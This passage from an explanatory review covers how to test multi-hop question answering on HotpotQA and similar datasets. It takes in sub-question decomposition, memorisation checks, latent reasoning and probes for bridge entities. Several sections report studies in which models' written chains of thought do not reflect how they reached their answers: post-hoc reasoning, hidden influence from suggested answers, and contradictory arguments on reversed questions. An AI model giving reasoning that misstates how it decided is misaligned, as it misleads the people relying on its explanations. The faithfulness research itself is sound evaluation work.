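4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael)

The models chose from four options, and the table shows the percentage they got right.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answer only | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
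| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer only | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |

Even when models answered all four steps correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right if they didn't write out their reasoning. Writing it out added 21.9 points. When they got three of the steps wrong, writing it out added nothing, presumably because reasoning can't make up for so many missing facts.

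Gu and colleagues also asked each step twice, once with the correct earlier answers and once with the model's own. The difference shows how much earlier mistakes contribute to later ones. Without written reasoning, the models got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time with their own earlier answers and 28.3% of the time with the correct ones. By these figures, most errors at the fourth step would have happened anyway, although Gu and colleagues stress that errors build up along the chain. The fourth step is harder in itself because it often combines arithmetic with an obscure fact.

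### Treating earlier answers as premises

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, did something similar with MuSiQue. They first gave models the sub-questions, their answers and the paragraphs, and asked which steps depended on which. They then withheld the answers, and finally the sub-questions as well.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the dependencies almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.4, but scored only 69.7 when it had to answer the sub-questions itself. GPT-5's scores were 98.6 and 46.8, although F1 also penalises long answers. A model can therefore plan the steps of a multi-hop question sensibly and still answer them wrongly.

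Liu and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 70B answer each sub-question ten times for every earlier answer it had given. For a two-step chain, the probability of a final answer $y$ is

$$p(y) = \sum_a p(a)\, p(y \mid a)$$

where $a$ ranges over the model's answers to the first step. As an invented example, suppose a model names *End of Days* seven times out of ten and *True Lies* three times. If it then answers "1999" every time after *End of Days* and two-thirds of the time after *True Lies*, the probability of "1999" is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.9$. The model is more likely to get the year right than the film. A tester who saw this would have reason to suspect a shortcut, because a wrong film should not lead to the right year so often.

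This method did slightly better than ordinary chain of thought on two-hop questions, with an F1 of 74.2 against 71.7. On four-hop questions it did worse, at 49.9 against 57.7, probably because a wrong early answer became a premise for everything after it.

Measuring how consistent the answers are at each step also helps to find the first mistake. When the final answer was wrong, the step with the least consistent answers was the first wrong step 70% of the time. Picking a step at random would also be right fairly often, since most of the questions have only two or three hops.

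A failed step can also mean that the model never received the evidence. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) checked for this at each hop on three datasets in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. In nearly half of the failures, the system had retrieved the right passage but could not extract the fact from it, and better search didn't fix those failures.

### Reading the steps that a model writes

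Current models often write a chain of thought before they answer, so a tester can read their intermediate answers without asking for them. Two studies of these chains seem to disagree about how often a correct answer follows from sound reasoning.

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, had people label 1,080 outputs from six models on HotpotQA and two similar datasets. They conclude that almost all correct answers came from chains with exactly the required hops, all of them correct. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead reports flawed reasoning in 67.9% of correct HotpotQA answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

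The second study used an automatic score and counted anything below 0.8 as flawed. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest rate of flawed chains, at 83.8%, but it may just have written longer chains with more room for error. Yadav and colleagues also draw too strong a conclusion. They report that HotpotQA had the most chains with unnecessary extra hops and that accuracy on it stayed high, so many correct answers must have come with imperfect chains. An extra hop is a much smaller fault than a wrong bridge entity, and a useful score should distinguish between them.

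A model can also give the right answer at the wrong step. *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (2023) describes a model that writes its own sub-questions and answers them. In one HotpotQA example, it gave the final answer in reply to the first sub-question, apparently because it had found that answer by a shortcut.

### Why correct steps may not have produced the answer

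A model writes its final answer after its reasoning, but the question and paragraphs are still in its input. If $q$ is the question, $C$ the paragraphs and $r$ the written reasoning, the model computes a probability $P(a \mid q, C, r)$ for each answer $a$. The reasoning has no influence on the answer if this is the same as $P(a \mid q, C)$. A model could correctly write that the film is *End of Days* and then get "1999" by matching the band's name, as it would have without naming the film.

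A tester has to change the reasoning steps to find out whether they matter. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced two ways to do this. One is to cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably didn't produce it. The other is to insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds a simpler test that replaces the whole chain with "...".

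Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, ran such tests on HotpotQA. They gave 300 yes/no questions, without the accompanying paragraphs, to a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The model inserted a mistake into one step of its own reasoning, rewrote the later steps and answered again. The accuracy figures below are for HotpotQA alone, but the rates at which answers changed are averages over HotpotQA and three other question sets.

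| Prompt | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, answer only | 77.0% | not applicable |
| Chain of thought | 87.3% | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions answered in one conversation | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions answered in separate conversations | 83.0% | 33.6% |

Writing out the steps improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the steps must have mattered for some questions. But a mistake in the steps did not affect most answers, and the model answered 77% of the questions correctly without writing any steps.

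If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, it hasn't necessarily ignored that reasoning. One sample question asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so changing 1996 to 1998 introduces a mistake, but the answer is still yes. A fair test needs a mistake that would reverse the answer, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes its test this way.

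Asking each sub-question in a separate conversation also prevents the model from putting the final answer in the first step, because it hasn't seen the full question. The second step gets nothing from the first except what the model wrote. This method lowers accuracy on HotpotQA by about four points, and its results don't show how the same model reasons when it sees the whole question.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tried suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of ordinary chain of thought by 21.3 points across the four question sets, and the suggestion never appeared in the written reasoning. With separate conversations, accuracy fell by 9.2 points.

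### What to change, and what to leave in

It also matters where the chain is changed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly copies the answer stated in it, often in the last sentence. If so, changing *End of Days* to *True Lies* in the first step would not affect the model's answer as long as the chain still ended with "1999". Changing only the last sentence would affect the answer a lot, but this would show only that the model can copy.

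A tester can avoid both problems by changing the first step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. For a bridge question, the text should also include a paragraph about the substituted entity that gives a different answer. If the tester changes Sachin Warrier's employer to Valencia Street Circuit Limited, a model that uses its steps should then answer "Delhi". A model that still answers "Mumbai" may have ignored the step, or it may have reread Warrier's paragraph and corrected the mistake. The continuation usually shows which happened, because a model that corrects itself tends to mention Tata Consultancy Services again.

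Comparing answers with and without a chain of thought is also not enough. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same when the model's initial belief was strong, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when it was weak. If the answer is the same both ways, the chain of thought may still be a faithful explanation of something the model had already learned.

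### Comparison questions asked in reverse

Another test asks the same question the other way round, without altering the model's reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, did this with 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether one film came out later than another. These resemble HotpotQA's comparison questions, but the models had to answer from memory.

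In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200, and the response they print gives the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" 126 times out of 200, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Each argument looks passable alone, but a model applying one rule consistently could not produce both.

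Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that kind leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

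Among 15 models, the rate ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. DeepSeek R1's rate was 0.37%. All these models are now old, and the better ones already did this rarely.

Changing the order of a question might also make a model recall different facts, in which case its stated reasoning could still be faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that this could explain some cases. For a typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts stated, such as two release dates for the same film. But in another 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, so faulty recall can't explain those pairs.

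HotpotQA would allow a cleaner test, because its paragraphs state the facts. A tester could ask whether Arthur Conan Doyle was born before Penelope Lively, then whether Lively was born before Doyle. If the model cited the right dates both times and answered "no" to both, one of those answers could not have followed from the dates. But the test only catches models that get one of the two questions wrong, and a model could answer both correctly without using the steps it wrote.

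### Right and wrong steps, right and wrong answers

The same four combinations arise whether a tester asks the sub-questions or reads the steps that a model writes.

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right steps** | The model can find the intermediate facts, and they support its answer. It may still have reached the answer by a shortcut or from memory. Changing a step and letting the model continue can help to tell. | The model had the facts at least once, so it may have failed to combine them. It may also have failed to recall one of them a second time, or worded a correct answer differently from the reference. |
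| **Wrong steps** | The steps don't justify the answer, which suggests a shortcut or a guess. But the model may have misunderstood a sub-question, or used evidence that it could not put into words. | The first wrong step is the best place to look for the cause. It is the cause only if correcting it also corrects the answer. The model may have followed its steps faithfully from a false start. |

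## Separating reading from remembering

HotpotQA's paragraphs come from the October 2017 Wikipedia, and both the articles and the questions have been public for years. A current language model has probably seen many of them in training. It can therefore answer correctly by remembering the answer, by remembering one hop and reading the other, or by reading both.

Yun and colleagues asked a language model who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, without giving it any text to read. It correctly answered "Mike Medavoy". The model may have recalled the company and then its founder, or it may have learned the answer to the whole question without connecting the two facts.

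### Six versions of one question

The question about the team of the Diamond Head Classic's most valuable player (MVP) is a convenient test case. A tester can change either of its two facts: that the MVP was Buddy Hield, or that Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings. The tester can proceed in four stages:

1. Ask the question without any text, and allow the model to decline.
2. Supply one gold paragraph, then only the other.
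3. Supply both paragraphs with a fact changed. Moving Hield to the Utah Jazz tests the second hop. To test the first, the tester can name an invented player, Daniel Morrow, as the MVP, add a paragraph that places Morrow at the Jazz, and leave Hield's paragraph as it was.
4. Replace every name in the question and the text with an invented one.

Here is what four idealised models would answer, if the team they remember is the Kings:

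| Text supplied | Remembers the whole answer | Remembers the MVP, reads the team | Reads the MVP, remembers the team | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kings | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Tournament paragraph | Kings | no answer | Kings | no answer |
| Hield's paragraph | Kings | Kings | no answer | no answer |
| Both, Hield at the Jazz | Kings | Jazz | Kings | Jazz |
| Both, Morrow as MVP | Kings | Kings | no answer | Jazz |
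| Both, all names invented | no answer | no answer | no answer | the invented team |

Real models don't fit into just one column. A model that knows the answer may still read the text when given it, so a correct answer without the text shows only that we can't use the unaltered question to tell whether the model read anything. Tests that remove a supporting fact have the same weakness. Changing a fact is more informative because the text and the model's memory then lead to different answers.

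A model can still pass some of these tests by using a shortcut. If only one paragraph mentions a team, the model can pick out that team without looking for the MVP. It would answer "Jazz" when Hield's team changes, and it would also find the invented team in the last row. Only the Morrow version forces it to choose between two teams. Invented names therefore rule out memory but not shortcuts, so a tester also needs misleading paragraphs.

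### HotpotQA without text

In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning set to the minimum, on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. The table compares the model's scores with no passages, with passages from a single search, and with the best multi-step search method they tried.

| Dataset | No text, EM / F1 | One search, EM / F1 | Best search in steps, EM / F1 |
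|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.5 / 53.2 | 57.2 / 70.2 | 67.8 / 80.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.6 / 49.0 | 36.1 / 42.0 | 73.7 / 82.5 |
| MuSiQue | 17.8 / 29.1 | 26.6 / 46.6 | 50.5 / 65.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model exactly matched 395 reference answers without retrieved text and 678 with the best search. So it got at least 283 questions right only when it had text. The number could be much higher, because the text may have led the model to miss some questions it had answered correctly from memory. Retrieved text can lower scores, as a single search did on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

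Jenkins and colleagues attribute the high HotpotQA score without text largely to stored knowledge. Guessing must also contribute, since some questions offer only two possible answers, but guessing alone is unlikely to explain a score of 53.2, because a model trained on HotpotQA questions without paragraphs did far worse in the MuSiQue paper. Without text, GPT-4o scored about as well as Gemini in Verma and colleagues' tests.

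MuSiQue's score is lower partly because its designers removed questions that their models could answer without text. This filtering becomes less effective as models learn more. Llama 3.3 70B, released three years after MuSiQue, has an F1 of over 26 on it without any documents.

Different models also remember different things. To estimate how hard each question was, Jenkins and colleagues asked the model each one ten times and recorded the share of right answers. On MuSiQue, the shares for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had a correlation of only 0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A tester should therefore run the no-text test more than once on the model under study.

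Dataset designers can't do that for every future model, so they use a panel of existing ones. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long documents, started with 1,604 questions and tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on them without the documents. It dropped any question that at least two of the models answered correctly, so a question that only one of them knew could stay in. The models were allowed to decline, which should have reduced lucky guesses.

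Questions based on newer sources also help separate reading from remembering. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the chemistry questions in HotpotQA with new ones based largely on recent research papers. Models did about equally well on both sets when they had the supporting documents. Without the documents, they did worse on the new questions, as one would expect if they had learned more of the Wikipedia material in training.

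### Were the questions in the training data?

A model that has learned the Wikipedia articles can answer many HotpotQA questions without having seen the questions. *Contamination* is the more specific problem of test questions appearing in the training data, perhaps with their answers. Researchers usually can't inspect that data, so they check whether a model can reproduce the wording of a question.

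*KMMMU* (2026), a collection of Korean exam questions with images, includes a test of this kind. Three leading models received the image and the first 35% of a long question, sometimes with the exam's name and year as a hint, and had to continue the text. They usually didn't continue it faithfully, and the results gave no strong evidence that they had memorised the questions.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a test in which six models filled in missing parts of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. All six did far better than the 5% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%, but never reproduced a missing question word exactly. The paper treats this pattern as a sign of memorisation spread across many texts. But a model that understands the subject will also guess better than at random,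 so partial matches are weak evidence of memorisation.

When the same study reworded the questions, most of the models became less accurate, especially when the new wording referred to something indirectly instead of naming it. The models may have memorised the original wording, or the new questions may be harder, because working out an indirect reference adds a hop.

A tester could easily run a completion test on HotpotQA by giving a model the start of a question and asking for the rest. If the model completes a long, oddly phrased question word for word, it has very probably seen that question before. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question.

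### Changing the facts

CRiT-QA is Yun and colleagues' version of MuSiQue with fictional facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 7B both had an exact match (EM) score of 0 on it when given no text, so the fictional facts kept them from answering from memory. When given the gold paragraphs, both models scored lower on the fictional facts than on the real ones.

Yun and colleagues attribute those losses to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. Their questions still contain real names, so the text contradicts what the models have memorised. But part of the models' original scores may have come from memory, and the rewriting could have made some paragraphs harder to follow. The experiment can't separate these causes. Rewriting the paragraphs in the same way but keeping the true facts would have helped separate them.

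In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered 300 HotpotQA passages in two stages, and their experiment suggests that rewriting matters. They first replaced names and other key terms, then paraphrased the result by translating it into Chinese and back.

| Model | F1, original | F1, terms replaced | F1, also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
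| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 60.2 |

The facts were already fictional after the first stage, so being unable to rely on memory can't explain the further drop in scores. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5's score more than replacing the terms had. The altered passages also seem to have come with new questions, which may have been harder. So o1-preview's 8.5-point drop in the first stage doesn't measure how much it had relied on memory.

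Wu and colleagues also asked sub-questions about a separate set of fictional passages. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the two-hop questions exactly right, but it failed at least one sub-question for 18% of those. For GPT-3.5, 57% of the exactly right answers came with a failed sub-question. Some of these failures may be due to wording, but the others suggest shortcuts or guesses that still worked after the facts were changed.

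Models often follow the text when it conflicts with what they have memorized. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) reports a test in which researchers altered the facts supplied with QASC science questions so that a wrong option became the right one. The model's accuracy on these questions was about 75%.

### Inventing every name

A cleaner method is to write the same text twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) does this for more than 6,000 documents based on the database Wikidata. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. All dates move by the same number of years, which preserves their order and the intervals between them.

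The 1,200 multi-hop questions come in matching pairs. One asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born (George Vancouver), and its twin asks the same about the invented Derek Veylan. The benefit of stored knowledge is then

$$\text{gap} = F1_{\text{real}} - F1_{\text{invented}}$$

The six models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. Without text, their F1 was about 20 on the real questions and almost 0 on the invented ones. When given ten documents, including all the necessary ones, they did as well or better with invented names than with real ones. The losses on CRiT-QA are therefore unlikely to come from an inability to read about unfamiliar things. Contradictions and rewriting are more plausible causes, because the invented names in SynthWorlds are new to the models but contradict nothing they know.

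When the models searched once before answering, the gap was larger than without text, by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 1.3 points for Gemini. When they alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was smaller than without text, by 5.2 points for GPT-5 mini and 10.3 for Gemini. The search system, which used a language model, found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. So in the full-wiki setting, stored knowledge can raise a score by helping to find the evidence, even if the model then reads that evidence properly.

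### Where Buddy Hield plays now

Some facts have changed without a tester altering them. A photograph in The Tribune's *Buddy Hield traded to Charlotte Hornets* (2026) shows Hield playing for the Golden State Warriors in January 2026. The report, from 23 September, covers his move from the Atlanta Hawks to Charlotte. Three days later, Sports Illustrated's *Bulls-Hornets Trade Grades* (2026) covered his next move, to the Chicago Bulls. He was still with the Bulls on 1 December, according to The Tribune's *'Buddy' validating Bulls' decision to trade for him* (2026).

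HotpotQA's reference answer is still the Sacramento Kings.

| Answer | Without text | With HotpotQA's paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento Kings | Out of date. The model may have learned it from old articles or from the question itself. | Right according to the text, and the only answer that scores. |
| Golden State Warriors | Out of date, but reasonable if the training data ended in January 2026. | The model preferred its memory to the text. |
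| Chicago Bulls | Right in December 2026. The model needs very recent data or a web search. | True, but the text doesn't support it. It scores 0. |

Without the paragraphs, a model should name the latest team it knows of and, ideally, say how recent its information is. With them, it should answer "Sacramento Kings" if the instructions ask for an answer based on the paragraphs. The HotpotQA question is in the present tense and doesn't include that instruction, so the tester has to add it. Otherwise, a model that answers "Chicago Bulls" has arguably done nothing wrong.

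The most informative result is an answer that changes when the model is given the text. If a model answers "Golden State Warriors" without the paragraph and "Sacramento Kings" with it, the paragraph must have changed its answer. This is good evidence that the model read the second hop, although it may still have remembered who the MVP was or picked the only team in the text.

Using facts that have changed in the real world avoids the odd details that edited paragraphs can contain. *MQuAKE* (2023) includes multi-hop questions about such facts and uses them to test methods for updating a model's knowledge. HotpotQA can supply only a limited number of these questions, such as those about teams and officeholders, because facts like birthplaces and release dates don't change.

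### When remembering matters

In ordinary use, people want correct answers, and a model can legitimately get them from stored knowledge. Someone who wants to know where Hield plays is better served by a model that has learned about the Bulls than by one that repeats a paragraph from 2017. A tester who claims only that a model answers general-knowledge questions well has no reason to exclude stored knowledge.

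A correct answer doesn't show that a model can chain facts if the model simply remembered the whole answer. But a model that reads Hield's name and then recalls his team has still made two hops.

A claim that a model bases its answers on the documents it receives must meet a stricter standard. A company asking about its own contracts needs every hop to come from those contracts, because anything the model remembers about similar ones may be wrong. Jenkins and colleagues read 50 wrong answers to MuSiQue questions and found that one recurring cause was that the system had the right evidence but overrode it with stored knowledge.

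Remembering also distorts comparisons. A search system that reaches an F1 of 70.2 on HotpotQA with Gemini 3 Flash scores 17 points higher than the model does without search, and a developer who reports only the 70.2 hides how much the search added. A new model may also beat an old one on HotpotQA because it knows more, so anyone who presents the improvement as better reasoning should show that it persists with changed facts or invented names.

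## Looking for steps the model does not write down

A model that has to answer immediately must work out any bridge entity internally, which researchers call *latent reasoning*. Given the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model could identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name, Lula. It could also give the same answer because it learned to associate "Superstition" with "Lula" directly.

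Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in Llama 2 7B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. Each layer updates every list, using information from earlier tokens and facts the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The model therefore has a limited number of steps between reading a question and starting to answer. A written chain of thought avoids this limit because each step the model writes goes back in at the first layer.

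HotpotQA puts both facts in the prompt, so a model has to find the right sentences among many others and connect them. Most research on latent reasoning instead tests facts the model learned in training, so it has to recall one fact and use it to recall the next. A model may be good at one task and bad at the other.

### Ruling out remembered answers

A tester might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The hidden step is finding her birth year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" must appear together in many training texts, and a model could answer correctly without working out the year.

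*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) introduces SOCRATES, a set of questions designed to prevent models from using shortcuts. It excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, as well as cases that models could guess. The best models composed the two facts in 80% of cases when the unstated intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

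This difference, which an average over all the questions would have hidden, makes the results hard to apply to HotpotQA, where bridge entities include people, companies and films. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in a survey, *Opening the Black Box*, that removing direct shortcuts between the first entity and the answer cut models' performance by nearly a factor of three.

Inventing the facts rules out remembered answers more reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 married couples and gave one spouse in each a birthplace. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

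They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions about these people, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 couples, the training included the two-hop question, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the models were then tested on these couples' two-hop questions.

The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so they hadn't made partial progress either.

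The same models could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a natural one. For example, after learning that a man called Kevin likes the programming language Python best, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and that the failures may come from the artificial way the models learned the facts. A fact learned in ordinary training has usually appeared in many contexts, which may make it easier to use as a second step. HotpotQA meets one of the favourable conditions by supplying both facts in one prompt, but it also adds eight distractor paragraphs.

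### The cost of each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find out how much training latent reasoning requires. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text contained every fact, for example that Jennifer's instructor is Robert. It also contained some of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" They kept the remaining questions for testing.

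The questions started from 100 of the people, so with $k$ hops there were

$$N_k = 100 \times 20^k$$

possible questions. The table shows how many the models had to see in training to answer more than 80% of new ones correctly.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

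Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. The figure for two hops may be too high, because they started with that amount and didn't look for the smallest that would work. With ten relations instead of 20, the required number of questions grew four- or fivefold per hop instead of tenfold.

Longer chains seem to need more training because they allow more combinations of relations, not because they contain more facts. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from the same amount of training as two-hop ones. Training on shorter questions first also reduced the amount needed, but it still grew with the number of hops.

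The number of layers also has to grow, but only linearly. The models found the bridge entities one after another in successive layers, and Yao and colleagues argue mathematically that a transformer working this way needs more layers for longer chains. Most HotpotQA questions have only two hops, so these requirements matter much more for datasets with longer chains, such as MuSiQue.

### Latent reasoning in the models of 2026

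Between 2023 and 2026, leading models improved considerably at combining stored facts without writing down the steps. A test from January 2026 uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Other questions use a number to identify an award winner or a US state, and some then ask for the winner's birthday or the state's motto.

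The chains link facts that are unlikely to occur together in training texts. Each type of question also has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The models had to begin their reply with the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% | 60% | 34% |

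The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which contained no useful information but gave the models more tokens over which to compute before answering. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, yet it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately. Gemini's scores are less certain than Claude's because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. The tester counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

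Related tests show that accuracy depends on the order of the steps as well as the number of facts. In one test, models had to add two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0% correctly and Opus 4.5 answered 85.7%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 36.0% and Opus 4.5's to 7.3%.

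A model can look up two numbers in the same layers and then add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. In this respect, HotpotQA's comparison questions are like the simple sums, and its bridge questions are like the harder version with the element lookup.

Later models can complete longer chains. In September 2026, Subramani tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions. He asked each question at least 20 times and checked that the reported number of reasoning tokens was zero. In one group of questions, the model has to start from a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the city.

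| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is an easy fact, but adding that step cut Astra's score by about two-thirds. Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's is two or three. The test was informal, and these four questions come from a selection that Subramani found especially instructive.

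Subramani suspects that *looping* helps Astra. A looped transformer passes its lists of numbers through the same layers several times, which would give it more chances to retrieve a fact stored in an early layer. But Raschka treats the reports about Astra's design as rumours, and the technology site Sify notes nobody has publicly confirmed that looping explains the model's behaviour.

If a model doesn't write down the bridge entity, that is now poor evidence that it took a shortcut. A model that can complete four hops internally can answer "Malfunkshun" without writing down Andrew Wood's name.

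### Finding the bridge entity inside a model

Researchers can also look for the bridge entity in the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured how strongly a model represents Stevie Wonder when it reads "the singer of 'Superstition'". Let $x^\ell$ be the list of numbers for the last token of that phrase after layer $\ell$. The recall score is

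$$\text{recall}^\ell = \log\, \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^\ell)\, W\big)_b$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers. $W$ is the matrix the model normally uses after its last layer to score every possible token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The subscript $b$ picks out the first token of the bridge entity's name. The formula therefore gives the log probability the model would assign to the start of "Stevie Wonder" if it stopped at layer $\ell$ and had to produce the next token.

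A high score could mean only that Stevie Wonder is famous, so Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues compared pairs of prompts. Changing the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" should raise the score for Stevie Wonder. In Llama 2 7B, such changes raised the score for the bridge entity in up to 71% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance.

The song's title might make the model recall the singer regardless of the rest of the question. One test of this kept the title "Superstition" but changed "a plagiarist of" to "the singer of". Changes like this raised the recall score in up to 63% of cases. So the model was responding partly to the wording around the title, but the effect was modest.

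For the second hop, the recall score was raised artificially to test whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. The effects for the first and second hops occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The 40% figure adds little to the separate results, because if the first effect occurs in 70% of cases and the second in 60%, both will occur in 42% even if they are independent. Results also varied widely by question type, with up to 23% of the 52 types showing both effects more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

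Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a more sensitive method called Patchscopes. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they took the list of numbers for "Imagine" after a given layer. They then inserted it into a second prompt, in place of a placeholder that followed descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model continued the text by describing whatever the numbers represented. If it described John Lennon, the numbers must have contained the bridge entity.

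The bridge entity appeared for 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. On average, it first appeared between layers 5 and 9 in the smaller models and at layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. The final answer, such as Yoko Ono, appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 70B, this happened at layer 31 on average.

One would expect this order if the model worked out the performer first. For the other correct answers, Patchscopes may have missed the bridge entity, or the model may have used a different route. Biran and colleagues think other routes probably exist. On questions with more than two hops, researchers have also found entities from later hops becoming readable before the bridge entities, which doesn't fit a simple hop-by-hop sequence.

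### Testing whether the bridge entity matters

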